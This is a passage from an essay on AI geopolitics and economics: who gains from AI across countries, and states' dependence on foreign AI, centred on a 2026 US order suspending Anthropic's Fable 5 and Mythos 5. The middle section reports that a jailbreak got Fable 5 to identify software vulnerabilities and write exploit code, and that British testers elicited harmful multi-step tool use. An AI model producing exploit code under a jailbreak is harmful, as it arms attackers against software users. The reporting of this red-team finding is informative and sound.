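Neither policy did much once an intelligence explosion was under way. In runs where denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, even strong denial delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. Acting sooner helped, and strong denial that began early succeeded in about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion. Without an intelligence explosion, denial often worked even when it began late, although that result comes from only about 80 runs.

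The results for an intelligence explosion depend heavily on how strong Sytsma assumed the policies to be. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, while λx can be as high as 0.50. In most of these runs λx therefore stays positive, so the technology gap keeps widening by itself. A policy that stopped the leader's AI research would do much better, but the simulations don't show how anyone could do that.

Most states could not carry out denial, because they supply nothing the leader needs. They could refuse to buy the leader's AI, but that is containment, which usually failed in the simulations even when many countries were supposed to be taking part.

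## Would people in other countries become poorer, or only fall behind?

A country's loss is absolute if its people become poorer than they were, and relative if they become richer but others gain much more. The formula in Davidson's essay for Forethought implies that the rest of the world's share of output could fall below 1 percent even as its output grew by half. Its people would then be better off, unless the population grew as fast.

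But falling far enough behind can also make people poorer. The world has a limited supply of farmland, copper and natural gas, and people in a country that had become a hundred times richer could outbid everyone else for them. Families in a country that imports its grain and fuel might then be able to buy less, even if their incomes had risen. A country that exports copper would gain from the same high prices.

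### Dividing the gains from a German factory

Suppose an American company's AI reorganises a German factory, and this creates 100 units of extra value a year. Running the AI costs 10 units, so the American company and the factory's owner have 90 to divide.

If only one company sells such AI, it can charge just under 100, and the factory will accept because a tiny gain is better than none. If several companies sell equally good AI, they will undercut one another until the price is close to 10, and the factory will keep nearly 90. Davidson made the same point, without figures, about a German factory. A single American supplier could take most of the gains, but if several competed, the German firms that provide the buildings, machines and workers might get most of them.

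A cheap alternative also helps the factory, even if it isn't as good. Suppose the factory could run an open-weight model that creates 60 units of value for the same running cost of 10. It could then gain 50 without the American company, so it won't pay that company more than 50. After the running cost, the American company earns 40, which is the difference in usefulness between its AI and the open model. This difference is called the frontier premium.

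| Who sells AI | Price | Factory keeps | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no alternative | just under 100 | almost 0 | almost 90 |
| One frontier supplier and a weaker open model | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Several equally good suppliers | about 10 | about 90 | almost 0 |

A real monopolist might have to accept less than the first row suggests, because it also earns nothing if the factory refuses to buy.

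The number of AI sellers matters more to outsiders than their nationality. A German monopolist would charge a German factory as much as an American one would. The profit would stay in Germany, but factories in Kenya and Brazil would be no better off. Two competing American suppliers would help all three factories far more.

This only works if the sellers don't all answer to the same government. If Washington put an export duty of 80 on every sale, American suppliers would have to charge at least 90 however hard they competed. The factory would keep 10, and the American treasury would collect the 80 that competition would otherwise have left in Germany. If there were an equally good Chinese supplier, the factory could avoid the duty by buying from it instead.

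Competition may also be hard to sustain. At a price of 10, no supplier in the example recovers what it spent on training, so some would eventually give up or merge. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, expected AI to favour a few very large firms. Building an AI system is expensive, but serving another customer costs little, so a single firm can supply a huge market. Firms with many customers also collect more data, which they can use to improve their products. Korinek and Stiglitz feared that the leading countries would become "superstar countries" and collect nearly all the profits from AI.

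A later newsletter from Forethought is more hopeful, noting that the makers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction of the value those technologies created. For now this looks like the better description of AI, since several firms are at the frontier and open models are not far behind, but an intelligence explosion could change that.

### What AI needs from other countries

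AI can't produce most goods without factories, land, minerals and skilled workers. Economists call these complements, because AI is worth more to someone who has them. Most of them are outside the United States, which is why Davidson expected much of the new industry to be abroad too. Forethought's newsletter also counts expert know-how, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands as complements.

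Owning something AI companies need is profitable only while it is scarce. German factories would be valuable in the first years, when AI companies had plenty of designs and few places to build them. If robots could put up a new factory anywhere in a month, the owners of existing factories would have little bargaining power. Skilled electricians and machinists would also have little once robots could do their work.

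Land and minerals should keep their value for longer, since nobody can manufacture more of them on Earth. Korinek and Stiglitz considered an extreme case in which machines can replace workers completely. In that case, wages are tied to the cost of a machine in the long run, and all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. A thinly populated country with a lot of copper could become very rich, while a crowded country with little land and no minerals would have nothing scarce to sell.

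But AI could also reduce the need for some resources. If it helped importers use much less oil, oil exporters could become poorer in absolute terms while the world overall became richer. Korinek and Stiglitz warned that the consequences could be dire for countries that rely on oil exports to pay for food. Rare earth exporters might do well at the same time.

### The loss of cheap labour as a way to grow rich

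Over the past fifty years, poor countries have had one very successful route to wealth: exporting goods manufactured by low-paid workers. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, where it had an advantage, but it built factories instead. According to Korinek and Stiglitz, exports along this route brought jobs, foreign currency and tax revenue, and companies gradually learned to make more complicated products.

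They worry most that AI will close this route, and they use a standard production formula to show how. World output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, including people's skills, and L is unskilled labour. The exponent α is capital's share of income, and the wage is (1−α)Y/L. AI that takes over workers' tasks raises α, which increases output because machines are plentiful, but also gives workers a smaller share. Wages fall if K/L is below e^(1/(1−α)).

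Suppose the world has 300 units of capital and 100 of labour, and AI raises α, capital's share of income, from 0.5 to 0.6. World output rises from 173 to 193, or about 12 percent, while the wage falls from 0.87 to 0.77, or about 11 percent. A country that lives by selling the products of unskilled labour therefore loses about 11 percent of its income. If the winners and losers lived in the same country, its government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, but no government can do that across borders.

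These are short-run results. Machines are more profitable after the change, so investors build more of them, which makes the remaining workers more productive. If capital and labour are the only inputs, and the long-run return on capital stays the same, wages eventually rise above their starting level. If land or minerals are scarce enough, their owners can capture the gains, and wages may stay below that level permanently.

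How soon cheap labour would lose its value depends on the price of robots. The blog ChatGDP, whose author makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries, gives the hypothetical example of a robot that does one person's job for $50,000 a year. An employer would save money by replacing a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but would spend far more by replacing a worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, who costs $2,000.

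At these prices, Malawian workers could still compete with robots in other countries. If robot prices halved every three years, they would reach $2,000 in about 14 years. But the worker in Lilongwe may have to cope with power cuts and expensive transport. If he produces only a quarter as much as a worker in Seattle, robot prices would need to fall only to $8,000, which would take about eight years. After that, falling robot prices would keep pushing his wage down for as long as he made goods for export.

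Losing export markets can't leave a country poorer than it would be with no trade at all, because its people can still grow food and make things for one another. But Korinek and Stiglitz describe a densely populated country that pays for imported food with factory exports. If those exports lost their value, its own farms might not be able to feed everyone.

All of this requires good robots as well as clever software. ChatGDP concedes that its argument is much weaker without them, because poor countries have many young workers and could specialise in physical work. If AI could do only mental work, manual labour might even become more valuable. The poor countries most at risk would then be those that sell office services. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested call centres as one replacement for factory exports, but noted that services a company can outsource may also be easier to automate.

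### Who owns the profits, and who can tax them

If American investors bought the German factory, its robots and production would stay in Germany. Germany's GDP would rise, since GDP counts what a country produces regardless of who owns the factories. But the profits would belong to Americans, and Germans might see little of the gain. Davidson asked whether American companies could use the money from AI to buy most of the world's physical capital, and left the question open. Foreigners can also buy American shares, and many European and Japanese pension funds already hold them, but poor countries own very few.

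An AI supplier is difficult to tax because it can sell in a country without having an office or a factory there. A multinational company can also shift profits to low-tax countries by choosing the prices at which its subsidiaries trade with one another. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested dividing each company's worldwide profit between countries by a formula. If an AI company makes a profit of 1,000 and 2 percent of its sales are in Kenya, a formula based on sales would let Kenya tax 20 of that profit. A formula based on where the company's staff and computers are would let Kenya tax almost none of it. They warned that even a sales formula might disadvantage developing countries. One likely reason is that people there have little to spend.

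Later in 2021, more than 130 governments agreed in principle on a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for large multinationals. A minimum rate makes it harder for companies to avoid tax altogether, but it doesn't ensure that the countries where their customers live get the money.

A government could tax purchases of AI instead. If the German factory already pays a monopolist nearly 100, it can't pay any more, so a tax of 20 would force the monopolist to lower its price to about 80, and Germany would recover part of the monopoly profit. If several suppliers were selling at 10, they would have no profit to give up, and the factory would pay the tax. But Germany wouldn't need such a tax, because it could tax the factory's gain of 90 as ordinary income.

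Such a tax works only if the monopolist prefers a smaller profit to none. The monopolist might stop selling to make an example of the country, or its home government might retaliate. Korinek and Stiglitz recall that when the European Union investigated Google for anti-competitive practices, the United States treated the matter as political and accused Europe of being anti-American. They recommend that developing countries set up a joint competition authority, since many have economies smaller than the market value of the companies they would be trying to control.

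### Estimates for AI like today's

The published estimates cover AI far weaker than superintelligence, and most of them find that every region gets richer. In *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) assumed that American productivity would increase over ten years by 1.5 percent in a low case and 4.3 percent in a high one. They adjusted the increase for other regions by multiplying three factors: how many of a region's jobs AI could affect, how well prepared the region is to use AI, and whether it can get the technology. They then fed the results into the IMF's model of the world economy. The table shows how much AI adds to each region's output after ten years if every region can buy it freely.

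| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe's single market | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Poor countries gain half as much as the United States, mainly because more of their people do farm and manual work and because these countries are less ready to adopt AI. This widens the income gap only slightly. If Americans were 50 times as rich as people in a low-income country, they would become about 51 times as rich in the high case.

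Cerutti and colleagues also modelled export restrictions that halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. Output in those countries is then about one percentage point lower on average than with free access. Better preparation narrows the gap with the rich countries but doesn't close it.

We can learn little about absolute losses from the model, because every region in it starts with a productivity gain and it leaves out unemployment. Cerutti and colleagues cite earlier research by Alonso and colleagues, who found that robots could reduce output in developing countries if they replaced unskilled workers. That result fits Korinek and Stiglitz's argument much better than the model does.

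Trade could spread some of the gains. *AI meets trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OECD group of mostly rich countries, found that countries slow to adopt AI can still benefit from cheaper imports made with it. But they have to adopt AI themselves to stay competitive in the industries it affects most. The World Trade Organization is more optimistic about total growth than the IMF economists. According to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*, the WTO projects that AI will raise world output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040, but expects the worst disruption among service workers, especially in developing countries.

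*The Next Great Divergence*, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in December 2025, counts 1.2 billion AI users after three years, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. Most of the world's people live in those countries, so the high share does not mean that AI use is common there. In some rich countries two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries only about one in twenty does. UNDP is concerned that these differences will reverse a long period in which poorer countries were catching up. Philip Schellekens, a UNDP economist, put that period at 50 years, according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025).

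A country can also have AI users but few productive uses for AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) measured how concentrated the value of AI use was among occupations in different countries, using data Anthropic collected on the use of its AI between January 2025 and February 2026. Developing economies scored close to 1.0, meaning that a small group of professionals generated virtually all of the value. High-income economies averaged 0.4 to 0.5. The data exclude people who use only other companies' AI systems, but they suggest that AI has barely reached most work in poor countries.

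### Does the Industrial Revolution show what to expect?

In 1800, income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali. Today it is about 25 times as high. ChatGDP, which makes this comparison, uses West African estimates for 1800 because there are none for Mali before 1950. Today's figure adjusts for lower prices in Mali, and at market exchange rates the gap would be 45 to 50 times. British income has risen more than tenfold since 1800, so Malian income has probably about doubled, even though Mali has fallen very far behind Britain.

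ChatGDP's model suggests how AI could do this again much faster. In the model, companies automate each task once a machine is cheaper than a person. Machines become cheaper everywhere, but poor countries automate later because their wages are lower and their machines cost more to buy and run. If machine costs halve every three years and a poor country's ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times higher than a rich country's, it automates about ten years later, since 3 × log2(10) is roughly 10.

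A ten-year delay, like Davidson's 14-year lead, matters more the faster economies grow. In the model's main scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully and then grow by 18 percent a year, which multiplies output about fivefold in a decade. After 25 years, average income in developing countries other than China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. These countries still become far richer than they are now. The model leaves out trade, though, so it can't show the losses that Korinek and Stiglitz feared.

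Some historical evidence supports the assumption of a long delay. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. New technologies reached poor countries sooner over time, and the internet arrived only about six years later than in rich ones. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used new technologies grew wider. AI seems to be following the same pattern, since chatbots are available almost everywhere but most of the productive use is in rich countries.

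Other parts of the comparison are less reliable. France ruled Mali until 1960, so late adoption of technology can't explain the whole gap with Britain. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the ChatGDP post, pointed out that the countries that did catch up, such as South Korea, used low wages to enter export markets and invested what they earned. If AI automates those low-wage jobs, poor countries lose this way of catching up. The author replied that his model was probably too optimistic in assuming that every country eventually reaches the same level of automation.

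Korinek and Stiglitz note that the Industrial Revolution at first made life worse for many people in British cities, and that life expectancy fell for a time. Later, employers needed large numbers of factory workers with some schooling, so they had a reason to support public education. Large workplaces also made it easier to form unions. If AI replaces labour, employers will have less reason to educate people or bargain with them. History is therefore a better guide to how far countries could fall behind than to how they would recover.

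### Cheap expertise

The optimistic case is that poor countries lack the expertise that AI could supply most cheaply. Rich countries already have many doctors, teachers and engineers. A nurse in a rural clinic may have no doctor to ask, so good advice on a phone could make far more difference to her patients than to people in London. AI could help a teacher with 70 pupils give each of them suitable exercises, or help a district office with three officials deal with its paperwork. Korinek and Stiglitz expected large gains in farming from software that takes account of local crops, soil and weather. ChatGDP gives the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough chemical engineers.

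Poor countries have sometimes adopted a technology faster because they had less to replace. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people send, save and borrow money by mobile phone. It spread quickly in places with no bank branches, and its success led to better phone networks and new companies.

To use this expertise, the clinic still needs medicines and electricity, and the chemical plant still needs spare parts and a reliable gas supply. Somebody also has to adapt the software to local languages and conditions. Korinek and Stiglitz thought governments would have to pay for much of this in health care and education, because private providers are often too small to afford it. A government that had lost its tax revenue from factory exports would find it harder to pay.

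Useful knowledge can improve people's lives without making their country rich. Korinek and Stiglitz note that medical advances greatly reduced death rates in some African countries where living standards stagnated. Cheap AI could have a similar effect. People in Mali might live longer and learn more while their incomes fell further behind Britain's.

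## What happens to a state's independence when its AI comes from abroad?

A clinic that takes medical advice from a foreign AI system can lose it whenever the supplier or the supplier's government ends the service. This risk was long hypothetical because American export controls had mainly covered AI chips and other hardware, as Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. But in June 2026, the American government barred foreigners from two of the world's most capable models for 18 days, with no exception for allies.

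### The order of June 2026

Both models belonged to Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. In April, Anthropic thought its new model, Mythos Preview, was too risky to sell widely because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave it to about 50 organisations instead, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries including power, water and health care.

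Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which draws on press reports, lists 14 of those countries. All are friendly to the United States, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Governments elsewhere had to hope that the companies supplying their software were among the partners.

Anthropic released two successors on 9 June: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5 only for vetted organisations to use in defending software against attack. Both had the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including the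 less powerful Opus 4.8, stayed available in the United States and abroad.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It soon emerged that the likely cause was a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon. They had used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the White House had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that the company's chief executive had declined, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

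Anthropic complied but objected. It called the flaws minor and argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything new. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to use a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, blocking this jailbreak didn't keep any new capability from China, though officials may have feared that worse jailbreaks would follow.

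These claims come from a company defending its product. On 9 June a researcher at AISI, the British testing institute, had written that his team needed only a few hours to get harmful answers from Fable 5. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps with software tools. British testers had thus helped to find weaknesses in the safeguards, but the order barred Britons along with everyone else.

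Access returned in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and people around the world could use Fable 5 again the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

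*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that sets out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company also promised American officials early access to important new models and computing power to test them. It made all these promises to the US government, although much of the world uses its products.

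OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, came under similar pressure. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had cleared. There were 20 at first, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that officials were approving them one by one. OpenAI called this a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. It released the model more widely in July, after CAISI, the American testing body, had evaluated it. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that the government was improvising a licensing system. The government had published no criteria, and customers it turned down had nowhere to appeal.

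The European Commission gave the mildest public response in Europe. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight while doing vital research. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few of them could have come to depend on it, but a hospital that had used it for three years would have lost it just as fast. Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau, two right-wing French politicians, called the ban a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to back companies such as Mistral AI. Other European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

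### Cutting off and watching

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how states turn economic networks against one another. Networks in finance and communications tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and officials able to use that authority, can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

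Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

AI has hubs at several layers, and they don't all give the same power. A chip cut-off works slowly, because a state that can't buy new chips keeps the ones it has, and its computing power falls behind over years. Chip makers also learn little about what their customers compute. American controls on China work this way. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few.

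Cloud services are easier to cut off because a provider knows who its customers are and can close an account in minutes. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. With these rules, the United States is deciding whom a data centre in another country may serve. That country's government may tax the data centre and supply its electricity but still have no say over its customers.

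Models that run on the developer's computers are the easiest to withdraw. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had shut both models off by that night. Running the models also lets the developer see much of what customers do with them. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and it later agreed to report malicious activity to the American government. A foreign ministry that used Fable 5 to prepare for trade talks with Washington would therefore leave a month's record of its preparations with an American company. Nothing in the June case suggests that officials read ordinary customers' questions, but the company that holds the records is subject to American law.

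A supplier can exert power through updates, even without cutting off access. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which blocks the Amazon jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Programmers in Nairobi and Seoul got a slightly worse product because of an agreement between a company and a government in another country. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can refuse such changes, and no one can switch the model off, but the state has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

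### What a state gives up to keep access

Months before the order, Tugendhat and Christopher Ahlberg had written about this kind of dependence in *The Two Empires of AI*. They consider a state sovereign in AI if it can design, train, operate, secure and deploy advanced systems without outside permission. They think this takes a small group of exceptional engineers and a great deal of energy and money, and that only the United States and China appear to have all three. Even the United States would struggle to meet this standard, since its AI runs on chips from Taiwan. It may be more useful to ask how much a government would lose by displeasing its supplier.

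Suppose that losing the best foreign AI would cost a country 40 a year, the frontier premium in the German factory example, and that switching would cost another 20 in the first year. Its government should then be willing to make concessions worth up to 60 to avoid a year-long cut-off. The supplier's government may never need to make a threat, because the other government's officials can work this out themselves. The cost of switching tends to grow over time. For example, a tax office that has stopped training people to check returns can't quickly go back to checking them by hand.

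Such concessions are hard to document, since a minister who drops a bill to avoid trouble rarely admits it. Cases outside AI are clearer. In March 2025 the United States stopped sending weapons and intelligence to Ukraine. It resumed about a week later, once Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. But Ukraine was fighting for its survival, and few governments would be as desperate if they lost an AI model.

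Trade pressure can weaken a country's laws in the same way. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, most of them American, and within days Canada announced that it would drop the tax. Canada was trying to protect its exports, not its access to technology, but a country that also depended on American AI would have had even more reason to give way.

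Running public services on foreign AI gives a government less control over them, even if nobody cuts off access. Suppose a benefits office uses a foreign model to sort claims, and an update leads the model to flag twice as many as suspicious. The minister has to answer for the result in parliament, but she can't inspect the model, and she can't refuse the update if the supplier has retired the old version. Voters can remove the minister but not the supplier. Tugendhat and Ahlberg expect this kind of dependence to become harder to justify as armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI.

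Hosting an AI company's staff and offices doesn't secure a state's independence. DeepMind, one of the world's best AI laboratories, is in London, but Google bought it in 2014. Tugendhat and Ahlberg warned that American export controls would apply to its work in a crisis. Martin reported that the June order could have stopped Anthropic's own staff in Britain and Canada from using the models.

### Talks between two governments

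A state that depends on foreign AI also has little influence over the rules for it. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks cover today's systems too. According to the official fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

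The announcement gave no date for opening the channel. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The talks did not settle anything about the AI race either. Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down or open its AI to China, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than Epoch AI's average of seven months.

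Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Global Times gives a more general account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in which Xi calls for cooperation against AI's safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control.

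Bessent's account is therefore the main evidence for the specific promise about military operations. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the promise would work. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid would count as a major operation, or how either side could check that a human had approved it.

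The incident channel had made little visible progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other. That is weaker than the agreement the White House had announced in September, which was to establish a channel. The dispute over chips also remained. China had threatened countermeasures against the American rules of 16 November, but its account of the meeting didn't mention them.

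Other countries could still benefit from all this. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 connected only two governments, but it made everyone else safer. But if an AI system running in the United States disabled hospitals in Brazil, nothing announced so far would oblige Washington or Beijing to warn the Brazilian government. The chip rules affect outsiders more directly, since a data centre owner in a third country may lose its Chinese customers through a decision its government had no part in. The rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or in how governments regulate it, as Vashistha (2026) argued in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*.

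### Is AI different from other foreign technology?

The June order can also be read as reassuring. It lasted less than three weeks, and users abroad kept access to every other Claude model throughout. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it badly wanted its foreign customers back. The American government also had reason to relent, because Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and a long ban would have sent customers to them.

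The next ban on foreign users might be harder to reverse. Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, Americans lost the models too and so had reason to want the order lifted. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers adopt such checks, a future order could shut out foreigners alone. The government could already choose between users of GPT-5.6, because it approved customers one at a time.

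States have relied on foreign technology for decades without losing their independence. Most of the world uses GPS, the American satellite navigation system. A GPS receiver only picks up a signal, so the United States doesn't learn who is using it, and jamming the signal over a region would also affect American ships and aircraft there. The European Union, Russia and China have also built their own systems, and an ordinary phone can use several of them. An AI developer, by contrast, serves each customer through an account, so it can see what the customer asks and can cut off that customer without affecting others. Several companies sell frontier AI, but switching between American suppliers gives little protection from Washington, which restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month.

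Imported weapons are a closer comparison. A country that buys American fighter aircraft needs American spare parts and software for as long as it flies them, and many governments accept this. If the supplier cut the country off, the aircraft could still fly for some time, but an AI model running on the supplier's computers would stop at once. Losing an arms supplier also hurts mostly the armed forces, while a country's hospitals, banks and tax offices could all be using the same AI model and would lose it at the same time.

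Software installed on a customer's own computers, including open-weight models, keeps working whatever the seller's government does. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), noted that American attempts to restrict the export of encryption software in the 1990s had generally failed. Encryption programs were small and anyone with a copy could pass it on, whereas foreign users of Fable 5 never had a copy of the model. Unless someone steals the weights, a government can keep a closed model within its borders far more easily than it could an encryption program.

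For now, a state that loses access to closed models but has enough chips falls back by about half a year, which most governments could tolerate. In an intelligence explosion, even a short interruption could be serious. If AI progress became a hundred times faster, as Kokotajlo imagined, a state cut off for 18 days would miss the equivalent of nearly five years of progress at today's pace.

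## How can other states keep access and bargaining power?

How much a cut-off would hurt a state depends on how fast AI is improving and on the size of the frontier premium over cheap or open alternatives. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, uses these two variables to describe four possible worlds. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium, and the names of the other three suggest where they belong:

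| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the scenario that resembles single dominance. One company or a small group builds AI that others can't copy, and more computing power keeps making it much better. The developers prevent others from training weaker models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The United States stays ahead in chips, its lead over China grows quickly, and it has the means and motive to keep the best systems to itself. To keep access and bargaining power, other states then need something the leader can't do without.

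Different strategies make sense in the other worlds. If progress is slow and the premium small, every government can get good AI, and the countries that use it in hospitals, factories and tax offices gain the most. If progress is fast and the premium small, competitors and attackers also get powerful AI, so a country needs strong cyber defences and institutions that can change quickly. If progress is slow and the premium large, the leader can give close allies better models than everyone else. States then benefit from allying with the leader, and those that don't have years to bargain or build an alternative.

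Open-weight models are about half a year behind, so the world is not in Chokepoint World now, but it could move there. Heavy spending on computing power could both speed up progress and widen the gap. Winter-Levy and his co-authors therefore look for strategies that work in several worlds, and they judge supply-chain leverage useful in almost all of them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* suggests a harder test of whether a strategy would still work in an intelligence explosion, when the leader's advantage could only grow.

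### Withholding the machines that make chips

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British research institute Chatham House, sets out four approaches for middle powers: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the US or China, share resources with other states, or hedge between suppliers. Specialising works best at a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that withholding it stops everyone downstream.

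The clearest example is the Netherlands, where ASML makes chip-printing machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Few of these machines go to American companies. Most go to TSMC in Taiwan and to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, which make the processors and memory that American AI runs on. A Dutch ban on sales to the United States alone would therefore achieve little. To hurt the United States, the Dutch government would also have to stop deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea, which would harm two states it would want as allies.

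Chipmaking machines that ASML has already delivered would keep working for as long as their owners could get spare parts and repairs. A ban on new machines would therefore slow the growth of AI computing power rather than stop it. Suppose the world's AI computing power rose from 1 unit to 3 last year and, without a ban, would keep tripling, to 9 units after another year and 27 after two. If a ban meant chipmakers could only repeat last year's production of 2 units, the total would reach 5 and then 7, about a quarter of 27. The real loss would be smaller at first, because TSMC could make fewer phone chips and more AI chips, and designers would keep improving the chips.

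ASML's sales were about €33 billion in 2025, or nearly 3 percent of the Dutch economy. A full ban would eliminate much of that, although ASML's foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss. Five American companies are expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That is a little over 2 percent of the American economy, and the companies would be unable to spend a growing part of it because there would be no new chips to buy. The Netherlands and the United States would have similar amounts at stake relative to their size.

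The Dutch would have more to fear from American retaliation. Brookings, an American research institute, expects Washington to respond even to a much milder show of independence by restricting advanced chips and cloud services, imposing tariffs on semiconductors or using its security relationships. The Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. It was also recently in a chip dispute with China. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and after seven weeks the Dutch suspended the order that had given them control.

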